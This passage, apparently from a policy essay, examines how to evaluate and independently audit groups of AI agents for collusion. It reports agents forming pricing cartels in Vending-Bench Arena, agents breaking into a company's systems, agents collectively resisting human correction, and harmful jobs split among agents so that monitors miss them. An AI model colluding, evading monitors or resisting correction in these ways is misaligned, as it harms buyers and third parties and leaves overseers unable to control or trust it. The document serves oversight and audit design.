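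| Third party | The colluding sellers, or the logs of the company that agents broke into | Buyers and competition authorities, or the company attacked | Price screens, then forced price cuts in a copied market; for break-ins, group tests in an isolated network | A competition authority, or a security regulator |
| Overseer | The organisation that runs the test or check | Evaluators, and everyone who relies on their reports | Comparison with a separate record, and planted deceptions | A body acting for those who rely on the reports |

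Third parties include overcharged buyers and hacked companies, which have little in common except that neither used the agents. They need two kinds of test, because a price screen wouldn't detect a break-in and a perfectly isolated agent can still match a rival's price. Knowing that the victim is a third party is therefore not enough to choose the right test, which is a weakness of the four-way sorting.

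The overseer row is the hardest to put into practice. A developer that tests its own model is an overseer, and it also holds the evidence and decides who may see it. It has good reason to want accurate results, but also reason to keep embarrassing ones private. A company can commission the audit of its own internal checking agents, but if regulators or the public rely on the result, someone else should commission it.

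### What developers test now

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models. In August 2026, Anderson found very little in them about groups of agents. The card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what groups can do. The only other test was Vending-Bench Arena, where Claude had formed cartels.

These tests cover few of the possible victims. Vending-Bench Arena can reveal harm to customers and competitors. Tests of what groups of agents can do help estimate how much damage they could cause together, but not whether they would collude. Neither shows whether an assistant would harm its user by trading favours with other agents, or whether two graders would grade each other leniently.

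A card published a few days later, for Claude Mythos 5.1, summarizes outside testing by METR (2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few of its own tests of skills such as open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. Those tests made sense for assessing how well the model could do AI research, but they show that a card can include an outside evaluation and still provide little information about collusion.

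Testing agents one at a time is no substitute for testing them together. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each accept human correction and still resist it as a group. Makins and colleagues found that monitors reading one agent's record at a time miss harmful jobs that someone has split among several agents.

Group tests are expensive partly because there are so many groups to test. Five models can form 70 groups of four if models can repeat, even before varying the prompts or the channels between agents. The pricing experiments suggest that the combination matters, so testing four copies of one model isn't enough. A developer could start with the combinations its customers use and add a few that include competitors' models.

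### Frameworks from Australia and Singapore

The Gradient Institute's framework for the Australian government offers a different way to choose which evaluations and audits to run first. Reid and colleagues describe it as a triage tool that helps a deployer identify how far the agents share an authority, pick suitable controls, and recognise the limits of what it can control. Policymakers can use the framework to identify gaps that no existing organisation can close.

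Reid and colleagues suggest requiring organisations that use the same marketplace to share monitoring data, so that someone can check for synchronised price changes or bids that reinforce each other and halt trading if necessary. They also suggest telling agents that monitoring is off and checking whether their behaviour changes, which is a useful test for overseers. On the open internet, a deployer can severely restrict its agent or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards.

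The framework shows who *can* act, and sorting by victim adds who would want to. The worrying cases are those where the people able to act have no motive to. Competing mattress makers could easily agree to share monitoring data, but they have no reason to stop a cartel they profit from. Pooling rivals' prices might also help their agents collude, so the marketplace's operator or an authority should hold the data. If the operator earns a percentage of each sale, it needs monitoring too, because higher prices may increase its income.

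Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Its guidance has four parts: limiting risks in advance, keeping humans accountable, applying technical controls, and helping end users use agents responsibly. Like much of the Australian framework, this is advice for deployers who are willing to follow it. A deployer that profits from high prices may not be, so the advice protects deployers and their users better than it protects the buyers their agents overcharge.

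### The audits that six companies have promised

The largest current plan for outside audits comes from the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls are partly "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

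That purpose fits the July incident well. Such controls could protect companies like Hugging Face, as well as evaluators, from agents that find an unauthorised channel. They would do nothing about a biased shopping assistant, or about pricing agents that read public websites, as their deployers intended, and learn not to undercut each other. These controls are a reasonable place to start if the aim is to prevent disasters, but users and buyers would need other audits.

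The pledges are also voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. To cover collusion, the contract would have to give the auditor records from many runs at once and let it test agents in groups.

### Auditors who need to be let in

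An auditor paid by the deployer has a reason to be lenient. This matters least when the deployer is also the victim, because a hotel chain that pays for an audit of its own purchasing gains nothing from a flattering report. It matters much more when mattress makers choose and pay the auditors who check whether they overcharge.

An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it audits. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it still needs companies to give it access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The three done without company involvement were all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

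Access can influence an auditor much as money can. If an auditor expects five more invitations and thinks a harsh report has a 20% chance of ending them all, it would lose one invitation on average by being harsh. METR was unusually open about this pressure in a footnote to its report on the July incident. It wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that its team worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. METR says these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission helps readers decide how much to trust the report, though they can't tell which passages would have been different.

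Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right about authority, but METR has published conclusions critical of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't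 capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. The review is good evidence that METR will criticise what it sees, but readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic's report left something out.

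Since then, Anthropic has given METR much broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as "employee-like" and sets conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the gaps, but readers still have to trust the auditor more than they did with the earlier, narrow October review, which was published in full.

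Outside audits can help even before the auditor reads anything, because a company that expects someone to check its records for completeness has a good reason to check them first. Anthropic's first search, which scanned about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four break-ins described earlier. According to Anthropic, the fourth came to light because staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the first search had missed.

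An outside commissioner could reduce the pressure on auditors by choosing them itself and guaranteeing their access for a fixed period, so that they wouldn't lose the next visit over a harsh report. The auditor should also choose which runs to examine. METR found out how much was missing from OpenAI's first set of transcripts through its own random check. Commissioners could rotate auditors too, as Tirole suggested for supervisors, but few organisations have the expertise, and a new one would need time to learn a company's systems.

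Independence won't be enough if nobody agrees on what an auditor should measure. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Collusion is slightly easier to measure, because other people can check the results of some tests. For example, they can check whether a checking agent caught the planted fault, or whether a message from the board matches a transcript. The auditors that the six companies hire could begin with tests like these, which depend less on the auditor's judgement and so leave less room for a company to influence it.
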